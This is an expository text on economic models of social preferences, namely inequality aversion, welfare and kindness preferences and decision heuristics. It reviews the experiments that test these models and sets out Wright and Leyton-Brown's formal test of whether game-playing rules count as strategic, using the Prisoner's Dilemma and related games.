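However, the prosocial option in these questions usually has both the largest total and the smallest gap. In the example above, taking $85 each raises the total from $110 to $170 and removes a gap of $90. The nine-question test therefore can't show whether a prosocial person would follow the welfare rule, the fairness rule, or neither.

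Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published a measure in 2011 that can help with this. Participants move a slider to one of nine positions, each giving some amount to themselves and some to another person. Six primary sliders produce a single angle:

angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

An angle of 0° means a person cares only about their own payoff, 45° means they weight both payoffs equally, and a negative angle means they will give up some of their own payoff to reduce the other's. One of the primary sliders runs from 100 for self and 50 for the other to 85 each, so its prosocial end has both the smallest gap and the largest sum.

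Nine secondary sliders separate the desire for the largest joint gain from the desire for equality. On a slider that runs from 100 for self and 50 for the other to 70 for self and 100 for the other, the total rises steadily from 150 to 170, so a person who wants the largest joint gain chooses the far end. A person who wants equality stops a little past the middle, where both get about 81. The angle cannot show this difference because it summarises how much weight a person puts on the other's payoff, and a person who dislikes gaps gives that payoff positive weight when ahead and negative weight when behind.

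### The two formulas economists use most

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote down a preference of exactly this kind. For two players, person i's utility is

U = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the person's own payoff and x_j is the other's. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Alpha (α) is how much the person minds each point of being behind, and beta (β) is how much they mind each point of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. With more players, a person compares their own payoff with everyone else's in turn and averages the penalties, but does not care about gaps among the others.

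A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the person would be willing to burn a dollar to shrink their lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider this very implausible, so they keep β below 1, but they set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

This makes an inequality-averse person quite different from a fairness player. Under the fairness rule, Row chooses M in the three-by-three game because of the outcome 5, 5. But Row's utility is 8 − 3β at 8, 5 and 5 at 5, 5. The first is larger for every β below 1, so nobody in the model would prefer 5, 5 to 8, 5 in Row's position.

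With α = 1 and β = 0.5, Row's utilities in the whole game are:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **M** | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **D** | −6 | 6.5 | −4 |

Row's best action is U against L, D against C and M against R. A person with a fixed dislike of inequality could therefore play any of the three actions, depending on what they expect the other player to do, whereas a fairness player always plays M.

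Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a formula that covers several kinds of preference:

when ahead: U = (1 − ρ)·own + ρ·other

when behind: U = (1 − σ)·own + σ·other

Rho (ρ) is the weight a person puts on the other's payoff when ahead, and sigma (σ) is the weight when behind. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives exactly the two-player formula of Fehr and Schmidt, so the two models differ mainly in the sign of σ. When behind, an inequality-averse person wants the other to have less, while a person with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences still wants the other to have more, though less strongly than when ahead. A further parameter lowers both weights if the other person has misbehaved.

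In an appendix, they give a version for any number of people:

V = (1 − λ)·own + λ·[δ·lowest payoff + (1 − δ)·sum]

Lambda (λ) is how much a person cares about the group, and delta (δ) divides that concern between the worst-off member and the total. The models and rules thus draw on different ingredients:

| | Own payoff | Gap | Sum | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | no | yes | no | no |
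| Welfare rule | only within the sum | no | yes | no |
| Fehr and Schmidt | yes | yes | no | no |
| Charness and Rabin | yes | only indirectly | yes | yes |

The gap enters the last model indirectly because, with two people,

lowest payoff = (sum − gap) / 2

In a two-player game, the lower payoff is half the difference between the total and the gap. If the payoffs are 8 and 5, for example, the lower one is (13 − 3)/2 = 5. So anyone who wants to help the worse-off player will behave partly as if they cared about the total and partly as if they disliked the gap. Researchers need three players, or carefully chosen payoffs, to tell these concerns apart.

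### Do people want a large total or a small gap?

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In two sessions, people chose between 400 for each player and a division that gave them 375 and the other player 750. About half chose the second, giving up 25 to end up 375 behind, which no inequality-averse person would do. When people could instead give the other player 750 without reducing their own payoff of 400, 31% still chose 400 each. None of the 36 people who chose between 0 for both players and 200 for themselves with 800 for the other chose 0 for both.

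Social-welfare preferences were consistent with 97% of choices in the two-player dictator games, and inequality aversion with 75%. A model that rules out few choices can score well on this measure, so Charness and Rabin also counted only the choices where each model allowed just one answer. Social-welfare preferences correctly predicted 87% of these choices, and inequality aversion 46%.

People cared about more than the total. Some participants chose payments for two other people, while their own payment was fixed and unknown to them. When the options were 400 each or 750 and 375, 54% chose the larger total. When the options were 400 each or 1,200 and 0, only 18% did, although that total was even larger.

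Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, pulled these concerns apart with groups of three. They asked economics students in Berlin to pick one of three divisions of money. The person deciding was the second in each division and got the same amount in all of them. These were four of the tests, each with 30 participants, with amounts in German marks:

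| Decider's position | A | B | C | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, first version | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Middle, second version | 21, 9, 3 | 17, 9, 4 | 13, 9, 5 | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| Richest | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| Poorest | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | 60% | 7% | 33% |

A always has the largest total. In the first version of the middle position, Fehr and Schmidt's formula favours C, even though both of the other people are worse off under C than under A. Only one person chose C. When the richest person decides, the formula favours A, because the decider's payoff is closest to the others' under A. Most people chose C, however, which gives the poorest person the most.

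The fairness rule for larger groups, which compares the highest and lowest payoffs, would lead to C in all four tests. It would therefore do better than the formula when the richest person decides, but just as badly in the first version of the middle position.

The cleanest comparison between total and equality is the case where the decider is the poorest. The lowest payoff is then 4 in every division, so concern for the worst-off person can't affect the choice. In this case, 60% chose the largest total and 33% the smallest gaps. Engelmann and Strobel also changed the first version so that the decider got 7 from A and 9 from C, and 77% still chose A. People were evidently willing to give up some money for a result that was better for both of the others.

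They then estimated the influence of each concern across all their tests. Each extra mark in the total multiplied the odds of choosing a division by 1.23, and each extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied them by 1.49. The gaps between payoffs had no significant effect of their own, but they appeared to matter a great deal when the worst-off person's payoff was left out of the calculation. Some of what looks like a dislike of inequality may therefore be a wish to help whoever has least.

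Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that economics students are unusual. They repeated two of the tests with students of economics and business and with other people. With the poorest person deciding, the results were:

| | Participants | Largest total (A) | Smallest gaps (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, economics and business students | 109 | 58% | 28% |
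| Munich, other students | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Zurich, economics and business students | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Zurich, others | 162 | 33% | 52% |

The last group included 62 bank employees without a college education, who chose much like the law and medical students. Political views made almost no difference. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose C.

Fehr and colleagues suggest that people who value efficiency tend to choose economics, and that the subject also teaches students that efficiency is desirable. Teaching can explain little of the Berlin result, since Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of an introductory course. The reply also notes that the total, the decider's own payoff and the two kinds of gap are linked, because any one can be calculated from the other three. A researcher therefore has to leave one out when estimating their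 effects, and the results depend on which one. Leaving out the gap when the decider is ahead, for instance, makes the effect of the total statistically insignificant.

The reply shows that the balance people strike between total and equality varies a lot with who is asked. It is weaker evidence that the people who chose C wanted equality, because an envious or competitive decider would also choose C. Moving from A to C takes 6 marks from one person and gives 2 to another, and both of them have more than the decider.

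All these tests use dictator games, which are a poor guide to people's preferences in other games if people weigh equality and efficiency differently when facing an opponent. Fehr and colleagues suspect that people do, because someone who decides alone has no rival and may feel more charitable.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a social preference

Suppose Row's utility in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Row's own payoff plus w times Column's. If Column cooperates, Row's utility is 3 + 3w from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when w is at least 2/3. If Column defects, Row's utility is 5w from cooperating and 1 + w from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when w is at least 1/4. Row therefore has no reason to defect when w is at least 2/3, whatever Row believes Column will do. If Row cares about the sum of the payoffs, w is 1, so Row cooperates, as a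 welfare player does.

When the weight Row puts on Column's payoff is between 1/4 and 2/3, Row does the opposite of what Column does. Row cooperates with a defector, because this gives Column 4 more at a cost of only 1, but defects against a cooperator, because cooperating would give Column 3 more at a cost of 2. Few people would call this behavior natural, and it follows from assuming that Row gives Column's payoff the same weight whoever is ahead.

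With the preference of Fehr and Schmidt, the game becomes:

| Row's utility | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Row defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a defector, Row always defects. Against a cooperator, Row is willing to cooperate if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.4. If both players meet this condition, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. The threshold matches the earlier one, since weights of 2/3 on Column's payoff and 1 on Row's own put 40% of the total weight on Column's, but Row now feels differently about being behind.

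Beliefs now decide the matter. If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability p, Row should cooperate when

p·(5β − 2) ≥ (1 − p)·(1 + 5α)

With α = β = 0.6, Row must be at least 80% sure that Column will cooperate. Because the model requires α to be at least as large as β, and β to be below 1, this threshold is always above two thirds. A person may strongly dislike inequality and still defect because they doubt that the other player will cooperate.

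Whatever the value of p, a welfare player cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives the largest sum, and a fairness player tosses a coin. In Hi-Lo, both equilibria remain even if players prefer a larger sum, but players who follow the welfare rule choose High.

This dependence on beliefs makes it hard to infer motives from choices. Charness and Rabin ran many games in which one player moved first and the other responded, but they could draw few firm conclusions about the first movers' motives because they did not know what those players expected the responders to do. The dependence on beliefs also means that a single selfish player can sometimes change what a whole group does. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions one such player can lead everyone to contribute nothing to a shared project, even if all the others care a lot about equality.

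### Kindness depends on what people believe

In all these preferences, each outcome has one value for a given person. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, models people who want to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. A person's kindness is

kindness = (payoff given to the other − equitable payoff) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

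The possible payoffs are those that the person could have given the other, considering what they expected the other to do. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest of these, leaving out choices that would have been wasteful for both. A player's utility is then

U = own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

where the other's kindness is what the player believes it to be. If the other is unkind, the player gains from being unkind in return.

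Suppose each point in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth X, and Row expects Column to cooperate and thinks Column expects the same of Row. Column could have given Row 3 points or none, so the equitable payoff is 1.5 and Column's kindness is 1/2. Row's kindness is 1/2 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. Row gets 3X + 0.75 by cooperating and 5X + 0.25 by defecting, so Row cooperates if X is below 1/4. If both expect defection instead, Column's kindness is −1/2. Row then gets X − 0.25 by defecting and −0.75 by cooperating, so Row defects however much a point is worth.

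So there are two equilibria when the stakes are low and one when they are high. Fehr and Schmidt also get two equilibria from a preference over outcomes, so the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't prove that a model has to include beliefs about beliefs. Rabin proves it with another game, in which two people would like to spend the evening together but disagree about where:

| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: boxing |
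|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: opera** | 2X, X | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: boxing** | 0, 0 | X, 2X |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to go to boxing. If player 1 thinks player 2 expects to meet there, player 2 is doing the sensible thing, with a kindness of 0. Player 1 gets X from boxing and 0 from opera, so player 1 goes to boxing.

Now suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 expects player 1 to be at the opera. If player 2 goes to boxing, it looks like spite, because player 2 is giving up X to deprive player 1 of 2X. Player 2's kindness is −1. Player 1 gets X − 1 from boxing and 0 from opera, so player 1 goes to the opera if X is less than 1.

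Player 1 compares the same two outcomes both times and ranks them in opposite orders. No table with one number per outcome can represent both rankings. So no potential function can express Rabin's kind of fairness, which has little in common with the fairness rule beyond the name.

The theory also predicts that Row will defect if Column is forced to cooperate, because Row then has nothing to be grateful for. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a Row with β above 0.4 would still cooperate, because the formula depends only on the payoffs.

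The evidence supports the theory's claim about unkindness better than its claim about kindness. In Charness and Rabin's games, people made a sacrifice to help another player in 44% of cases when that player had made no choice, 36% when that player had helped them, and 11% when that player had hurt them. The games in these groups were not identical, and the last figure comes from only 66 decisions. Still, people seem willing to help without first being treated kindly, but less willing after being treated unkindly.

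### Describing the steps instead of the preference

Economists who write down a utility function usually claim only that people choose *as if* they calculated it. In *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game*, Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin (2012) tried to describe the steps people actually take when they choose. They used the *mini-ultimatum game*, in which a proposer picks one of two divisions of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

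Seventy students in Zurich responded to 24 offers each. Hertwig and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their pattern of rejections and described each group with a decision tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order. A responder in the second group first checks that their own payoff is above zero. If it is also at least as large as the proposer's, they accept. If it is smaller, they accept only if it at least matches what the other division would have given them.

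The rejection rates reported for each group also make it possible to work out how well a forecaster would have done by predicting acceptance every time:

| Tree | People | Questions, in order | Correct | Correct if always "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 30 | Do I get anything? | 100% | 100% |
| Priority | 6 | Do I get anything? As much as the proposer? As much as in the other division? | 95% | 72% |
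| Priority+1 | 21 | The same, then: would I have proposed this? | 88% | 89% |
| Mirror | 13 | Do I get anything? Would I have proposed this? | 67% | 71% |

Only the priority tree does clearly better than this crude forecast, and it describes just six people. Hertwig and colleagues also built the trees after seeing the choices and had too little data to test them on new people or games.

Response times are better evidence, because they were not used to build the trees. If people answer questions one at a time and stop as soon as they can, the same person should take longer over offers that need more questions, whereas someone who works out every term of a utility function each time should take about as long over every offer. People in the priority group took 3.5 seconds on average when the comparison with the proposer was enough, and about 5 seconds when they also had to consider the other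 division. In the priority+1 group, the question about the other division made no significant difference, but asking what they would have proposed raised the average from 4.7 to 6.1 seconds.

The three researchers disagree about whether the trees are a quick way of carrying out social preferences and lead to the same choices, or are a rival theory that can predict different ones.

Someone who follows the welfare or fairness rule will sometimes choose differently from someone who cares about the sum of the payoffs or the gap between them. This can happen when two players choose at the same time, because the person who cares about the sum or the gap must first form a belief about what the other player will do. A responder in the mini-ultimatum game already knows what the proposer has done, so a decision tree and a utility function can produce the same choices there by different steps.

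## Why these rules do not count as strategic reasoning

A player can apply the welfare or fairness rule without forming any belief about the other player. But that is a fact about how the rules are written, and a procedure that uses beliefs might produce the same choices. In the three-by-three game, for example, a maxmax Row plays U because 9 is the largest payoff Row could get. Another Row might expect Column to play L, compare the payoffs 9, 5 and 1, and play U as a best response. In every game, a maxmax action is a best response to the belief that the other player will choose the action that makes the largest payoff possible.

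This distinction matters for the level models because an estimate of how many people are at level 0 means little if the level-0 rule could involve hidden reasoning about opponents. The risk is greater when a program learns the rule from data, because nobody has written the rule down and checked it. D'Eon and colleagues proved that the level-0 part of GameNet, a neural network of this kind, can compute a noisy best response to a maxmax opponent.

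*Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) gives the usual definition, under which behaviour is strategic if it responds to the anticipated actions of others and nonstrategic otherwise. Wright and Leyton-Brown turned this into a formal test that depends only on what a rule chooses in different games, so the wording of the rule does not affect the result.

### Two conditions for strategic play

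Wright and Leyton-Brown published the test in 2020 and revised it in 2022, changing the definitions and renumbering the theorems. In the revision, a rule must meet two conditions to count as strategic; otherwise it is nonstrategic.

The first condition is *other responsiveness*. There must be at least one pair of games in which the player's own payoffs are the same, only other players' payoffs differ, and the rule leads to different behaviour. The revision includes this pair:

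| First game | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

| Second game | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoffs are the same in both games. Column always earns more from L in the first game and from R in the second, so a Row player who expects Column to be selfish plays U in the first and D in the second.

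A welfare player makes the same switch, because the largest sum is at U and L in the first game and at D and R in the second. A fairness player does too, because in the first game both outcomes in row U have a gap of 0 and both in row D have a gap of 1, and in the second the gaps are reversed. Both rules therefore meet the first condition, so if they are nonstrategic, they must fail the second.

The second condition is *domination aversion*. Suppose one action pays Row more than another whatever Column does. If the difference is large enough, Row must choose the worse action with a probability as close to zero as anyone cares to specify. More exactly, for every probability δ above 0 and every finite set V of payoffs, there must be a margin ζ (zeta) such that Row plays an action with probability below δ whenever

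- some other action beats it by at least ζ against everything Column can do, and
- all of Row's payoffs, apart from those of the better action, belong to V.

This does not require Row to avoid every dominated action. A player who follows quantal response sometimes chooses one by mistake, but does so less often as the mistake becomes more expensive. For this player a margin of

ζ = −ln(δ) / λ

is enough. With a precision of λ = 1, a difference of 4.6 points keeps the worse action below 1%. With λ = 0.2, it takes 23 points.

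Wright and Leyton-Brown considered requiring only that players sometimes respond to their own payoffs. They rejected this condition because a player who aims for low payoffs would meet it.

In 2020, Wright and Leyton-Brown used a different second condition, *dominance responsiveness*. A player must behave differently in two games if an action strictly dominates all the others in the first and another action strictly dominates it in the second, however small the payoff differences. Suppose Row rounds every payoff down to a whole number and then works out a Nash equilibrium. If U always gives 3.8 and D always gives 3.4, Row sees only 3s, even after the two actions swap payoffs. The 2020 condition therefore makes this Row nonstrategic, which seems wrong for a player who calculates equilibria. Under the 2022 condition Row is strategic, because payoffs that differ by a whole point or more still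 differ after rounding.

The two conditions deal with disguised beliefs because any best response to a domination-averse opponent, exact or noisy, meets both. If Column's payoffs change enough to make a different action clearly better for Column, Column's behaviour changes, and in some games that changes Row's best response. A rule that fails either condition therefore can't be a best response to such an opponent. Maxmax can still be described as a best response to a belief, but that belief never changes when Column's incentives do. D'Eon and colleagues express this idea directly with a definition from Wright and Leyton-Brown, under which a rule is *weakly nonstrategic* if it can't be written as a noisy best response to an opponent who favours any action that dominates by a large enough margin.

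Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium count as strategic, and so do players at level 2 and above in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. Whether level-1 players count as strategic depends on what level 0 does. A level-1 Row who responds to random play averages only their own payoffs, so Column's payoffs never affect the choice and Row counts as nonstrategic. If level-0 players follow maxmax instead, a level-1 Row in the pair of games above expects L in the first and R in the second, switches from U to D, and counts as strategic. The earlier estimate that 32% of players are at level 0 came from a model with a random level 0, so it leaves out the level-1 players, who are also nonstrategic by this test.

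### One number for each outcome

Wright and Leyton-Brown call a rule *elementary* if it follows the two steps described earlier, applying a potential function and then any response rule. Maxmax, maxmin, minimax regret, the welfare rule, the fairness rule and their graded versions are all elementary.

Without a further restriction, however, every rule would be elementary, because one number can hold two payoffs. If all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the formula

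100 × own payoff + other's payoff

turns 3, 7 into 307. Row could read both payoffs back from that number, reconstruct the game and calculate a Nash equilibrium. Economists call this trick *dimension smuggling*.

To prevent it, the 2022 revision allows only two kinds of potential function. A *dictatorial* function uses only one player's payoff. A *non-encoding* function combines payoffs so that you can't tell from the result, even roughly, how large any one of them was. For example, a sum of 13 could come from payoffs of 8 and 5 or 1,008 and −995, and a gap of 3 could come from 8 and 5 or 1,008 and 1,005.

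It would not be enough to require that different payoff profiles sometimes produce the same number. Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example

10 × (x rounded down) + e^y / (1 + e^y)

where x and y are the two payoffs. The second term always lies between 0 and 1. The profiles 3.4, 0 and 3.8, 0 both produce 30.5, so nobody can recover x exactly. But anyone who sees 30.5 knows that y is 0 and that x is at least 3 and less than 4, which is plenty for strategic reasoning.

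Every weighted sum of payoffs passes. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequality aversion also passes. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the payoff pairs (5, 5) and (1,005, −995) both give the player a utility of 5. So a player can have a sophisticated view of what makes an outcome good and still follow an elementary rule, as long as they use nothing else about the outcome.

### The proof: swapping the rows

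The central theorem is that no elementary rule is strategic. For the welfare rule, the proof needs two games built from only two payoff profiles, 3, 0 and 0, 3:

| First game | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

| Second game | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: D** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In the first game, Row gets 3 by playing U and 0 by playing D, whatever Column does. The second game swaps the rows, so D is the dominant action. But the two players' payoffs sum to 3 in every outcome of both games. A player who looks only at sums sees the same table of four 3s in both games and must behave the same way in each.

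Under the 2020 definition the proof is already complete, because a strategic player has to react to any such reversal. Under the 2022 definition, 3 points may be too small a margin for this player to notice. Replacing the payoffs 3, 0 with 1,000, −997 widens the margin and keeps the sum at 3. The margin can be made as large as needed, as long as Column's payoff falls by the same amount. The ban on encoding guarantees that such a pair of profiles always exists. If the player were domination averse, a large enough margin would bring the probability of D below one half in the first game and the probability of U below one half in the second. No single behaviour can do both, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

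The fairness rule fails in the same way when U always leads to (5, 5) and D to (1, 1). Row loses 4 points by playing D, but every gap between payoffs is 0, and swapping the rows doesn't change that. Replacing (5, 5) with (1001, 1001) raises the loss to 1,000 points without changing any gap.

The proof does not depend on the response rule, so it covers players who judge an action by its best cell, its worst cell or its average, and players who choose with graded probabilities. It even covers a Row player who treats the table of sums as a new game and calculates its equilibrium.

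A welfare player still cares about their own payoff. Adding 1,000 to everything that Row gets from U, with Column's payoffs unchanged, makes a welfare Row more likely to choose U. The rule does not count as strategic because a large enough loss for Column can cancel any gain for Row. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at the start, a welfare player gives up only 1 or 2 points by cooperating, and a strategic player with noisy responses might do that too. The two would act differently if the sacrifice became enormous and the totals stayed the same, but experimenters are unlikely to pay for a test with stakes that large.

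Own-payoff rules fail the first condition instead of the second. They use only Row's own payoffs, so Row's choice stays the same when only Column's payoffs change. Swapping the rows does change the table that the player uses, and a maxmax player switches from U to D, as a strategic player would.

Conversely, a player who is domination averse but never reacts to others' payoffs always follows an elementary rule, because the player's own payoff can serve as the number for each outcome. Every domination-averse rule is therefore either elementary or strategic, but not both. This is Theorem 24 in the 2020 text and Theorems 3 and 4 in the revision.

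### Mixing rules and applying them in order

Wright and Leyton-Brown had replaced the random level-0 player with a mixture of several simple rules, so they also needed to know whether a mixture of nonstrategic rules is nonstrategic. The theorem about elementary rules doesn't settle this, because a mixture of elementary rules need not be elementary.

Suppose Row follows maxmax half the time and the welfare rule half the time, in this game:

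| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 0 | 4, 10 |

Both rules pick D, so Row never plays U. If the outcome at U and L changes from 2, 6 to 6, 2, maxmax switches to U, because 6 is more than 4, but the welfare rule stays with D, where the sum is 14. Row then plays U half the time. The sum at U and L is 8 in both versions, so a player who saw only sums could not react to the change. Seeing only their own payoffs would let a player react to it, but they would miss the changes in Column's payoffs that affect the welfare half of the mixture. Wright and Leyton-Brown showed in 2020 that a pair of games like this rules out every potential function that their definition allows.

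The 2022 revision proves that the mixture is still nonstrategic. Suppose the payoff profiles in the two games with swapped rows are (1,000, −997) and (0, 3). The maxmax half of the mixture always chooses the action that gives Row 1,000. All four outcomes have the same sum, so the welfare half chooses each action with equal probability. Row therefore plays the dominated action 25% of the time, and still does so if the 1,000 becomes a million and Column's loss grows enough to keep the sums equal.

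The same reasoning applies to any mixture of elementary rules. If none of the rules responds to the other player's payoffs, neither does the mixture, so it fails the first condition. If one of them does respond and has a weight of w, that rule behaves identically in the two games. It therefore puts a probability of at least one half on the same action in both, and in one of the games that action is dominated. The mixture then plays a dominated action with a probability of at least w/2, however much payoff this loses, and fails the second condition.

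When w is small, this distinction is subtle. A Row who follows the welfare rule 2% of the time might choose a terrible action 1% of the time, which would look like carelessness in an experiment.

The mixture in Wright and Leyton-Brown's own model leaves out any rule that does not distinguish between the actions in a particular game. With four equal sums, the welfare rule would drop out, and the remaining maxmax player would never choose the dominated action. But a small change in the payoffs can lead Row to choose it again. If U always leads to 1,000, −997 and D to 0, 4, the sums are 3 and 4, so the welfare rule recommends D and stays in the mixture. Row then chooses D half the time, and each time gets 1,000 points less than U would have given. The revision proves that mixtures with this kind of filter are nonstrategic too.

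A more general theorem from 2020 covers any way of combining elementary rules. It requires that the numbers behind the rules, taken together, don't reveal any player's payoff. A combination of maxmax and the welfare rule does not meet this requirement, because maxmax uses Row's payoff and the welfare rule uses the sum of both payoffs, so subtracting the first from the second gives Column's payoff.

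Some combinations of the two kinds of number are strategic by the 2022 test. Suppose Row first checks for dominated actions. If there are any, Row picks at random among the other actions, and if there are none, Row follows the welfare rule. Each step is elementary, because the first uses only Row's own payoffs and the second uses only sums. Together, though, they meet both conditions of the test. Row never plays a dominated action, which satisfies the second condition. In the pair of games used for the first condition, Row has no dominated action, so Row follows the welfare rule and switches from U to D.

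This Row counts as strategic without predicting what Column will do, which is a weakness in the test if "strategic" means reasoning about others. It is easy to imagine a person like this, who aims for the largest total but refuses to play an action that is certain to lower their own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that person would defect, while a welfare player would cooperate.

Wright and Leyton-Brown deliberately use a weak requirement for strategic play, so that a rule that fails it is clearly nonstrategic. They prove that no finite list of elementary rules applied in this way can reproduce Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium or the higher levels of reasoning in every game. They call such lists in some sense less strategic than the standard models, and leave open whether strategic reasoning comes in degrees that differ from the number of steps a player thinks ahead.

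### Cases that test the definition

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so Row can work out Column's payoffs by changing the sign of its own. Row can then find an equilibrium by choosing the probabilities that maximise its worst-case average payoff, which is maxmin with randomisation allowed. This uses only Row's own payoffs, so the definition seems to classify textbook equilibrium play as nonstrategic.

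Wright and Leyton-Brown reply that a player who followed this rule would treat every game as if it were zero-sum. Suppose Row gets 1 at (U, L) and at (D, R) and nothing elsewhere, and Column loses whatever Row gains. Row should toss a coin to choose between U and D, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Row's payoffs are the same in the first game of the pair above, where L is always better for Column. A Row who followed the rule would still toss a coin there and average 0.5, but by looking at Column's payoffs, Row would see that a selfish Column plays L, and would play U and get 1. The test classifies rules by what they do across all games, so a nonstrategic rule can still agree with equilibrium in a particular kind of game.

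Similarly, the welfare rule leads both players in Hi-Lo to High, the better of the two equilibria. Wright and Leyton-Brown make the same reply about the wider class of games in which one number per outcome is enough to find an equilibrium.

A second objection is that the welfare rule does involve a belief, that the other player will do their part. In the three-by-three game, the rule leads Row to play D, which is the best response if Row is confident that Column will do their part by playing C.

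This reading fails in other games if Row wants a high payoff for themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Row who is confident that Column will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. No belief makes a dominated action the best response, yet the welfare rule sometimes recommends one. For the fairness rule, the reading fails even in the three-by-three game. A fairness Row plays M in the hope of 5, 5, but a Row who expected Column to play L would get 9 from U.

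The reading works better if Row wants a large total, which is a social preference. D is then Row's best response to C, and the idea is close to team reasoning, in which each player asks what is best for the group and does their part. But Row's belief about Column depends only on the sums, not on Column's own payoffs. When Column has the extra action X, for example, Row would have to expect Column to choose it, even though C always gives Column a higher payoff.

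When players have social preferences, the result of the test depends on which payoffs the table lists. Suppose Row cares only about the total and forms careful beliefs about a selfish Column. If the table lists money, Row is indifferent between (1,000, −997) and (0, 3), so Row fails the second condition and counts as nonstrategic despite reasoning about Column. But the theory is about utilities, so the table should list what Row cares about, which here is the sum. Row then avoids actions that yield low sums and reacts when Column's incentives change, and so counts as strategic. The welfare rule remains nonstrategic even when sums are entered as Row's payoffs, because it becomes maxmax applied to those sums and fails the first condition by ignoring Column's payoffs.

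Nonstrategic players can still think carefully. D'Eon and colleagues describe level-0 players as people who may carry out any computation short of forming beliefs about opponents and best-responding to them. In the ranking Spiliopoulos and Hertwig report, the fairness rule even requires more mental operations than level-2 reasoning.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also point out that strategic reasoning can be easy to compute. A computer can quickly find a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate their actions through shared random signals, but no elementary rule can find one in every game. An elementary rule, on the other hand, can be extremely complicated, because the definition does not limit how a player uses the table of numbers. ElementaryNet, the model that D'Eon and colleagues built to be provably nonstrategic, uses neural networks for that step.

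## Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Row scores the two actions as follows:

| Rule | What Row compares | Cooperate | Defect | Row's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | Best own payoff | 3 | 5 | Defect |
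| Maxmin | Worst own payoff | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 2 | 0 | Defect |
| Max symmetric | Own payoff if both do the same | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Welfare | Largest sum | 6 | 5 | Cooperate |
| Fairness | Smallest gap | 0 | 0 | Either |

Maxmax, maxmin and minimax regret lead to defection in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is always dominant.

A max symmetric player cooperates without looking at Column's payoffs at all, so a person who cooperates need not care about the other player.

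Raising the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 8 makes the two rules that lead to cooperation in the original game recommend different actions. Max symmetric players still cooperate, but the welfare rule now recommends both actions. The payoffs sum to 8 when exactly one player defects and to only 6 when both cooperate, and Row can reach 8 either by defecting against a cooperator or by cooperating with a defector. Two welfare players who choose by coin toss average 3 points each, the same as from mutual cooperation, but their payoffs depend far more on luck.

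In 1965 Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah added the condition that mutual cooperation must give the largest total. Many later researchers kept it, so many experiments leave out games that don't meet it. The welfare rule and max symmetric agree in every game that does, so experiments using only those games can't show which rule people follow.

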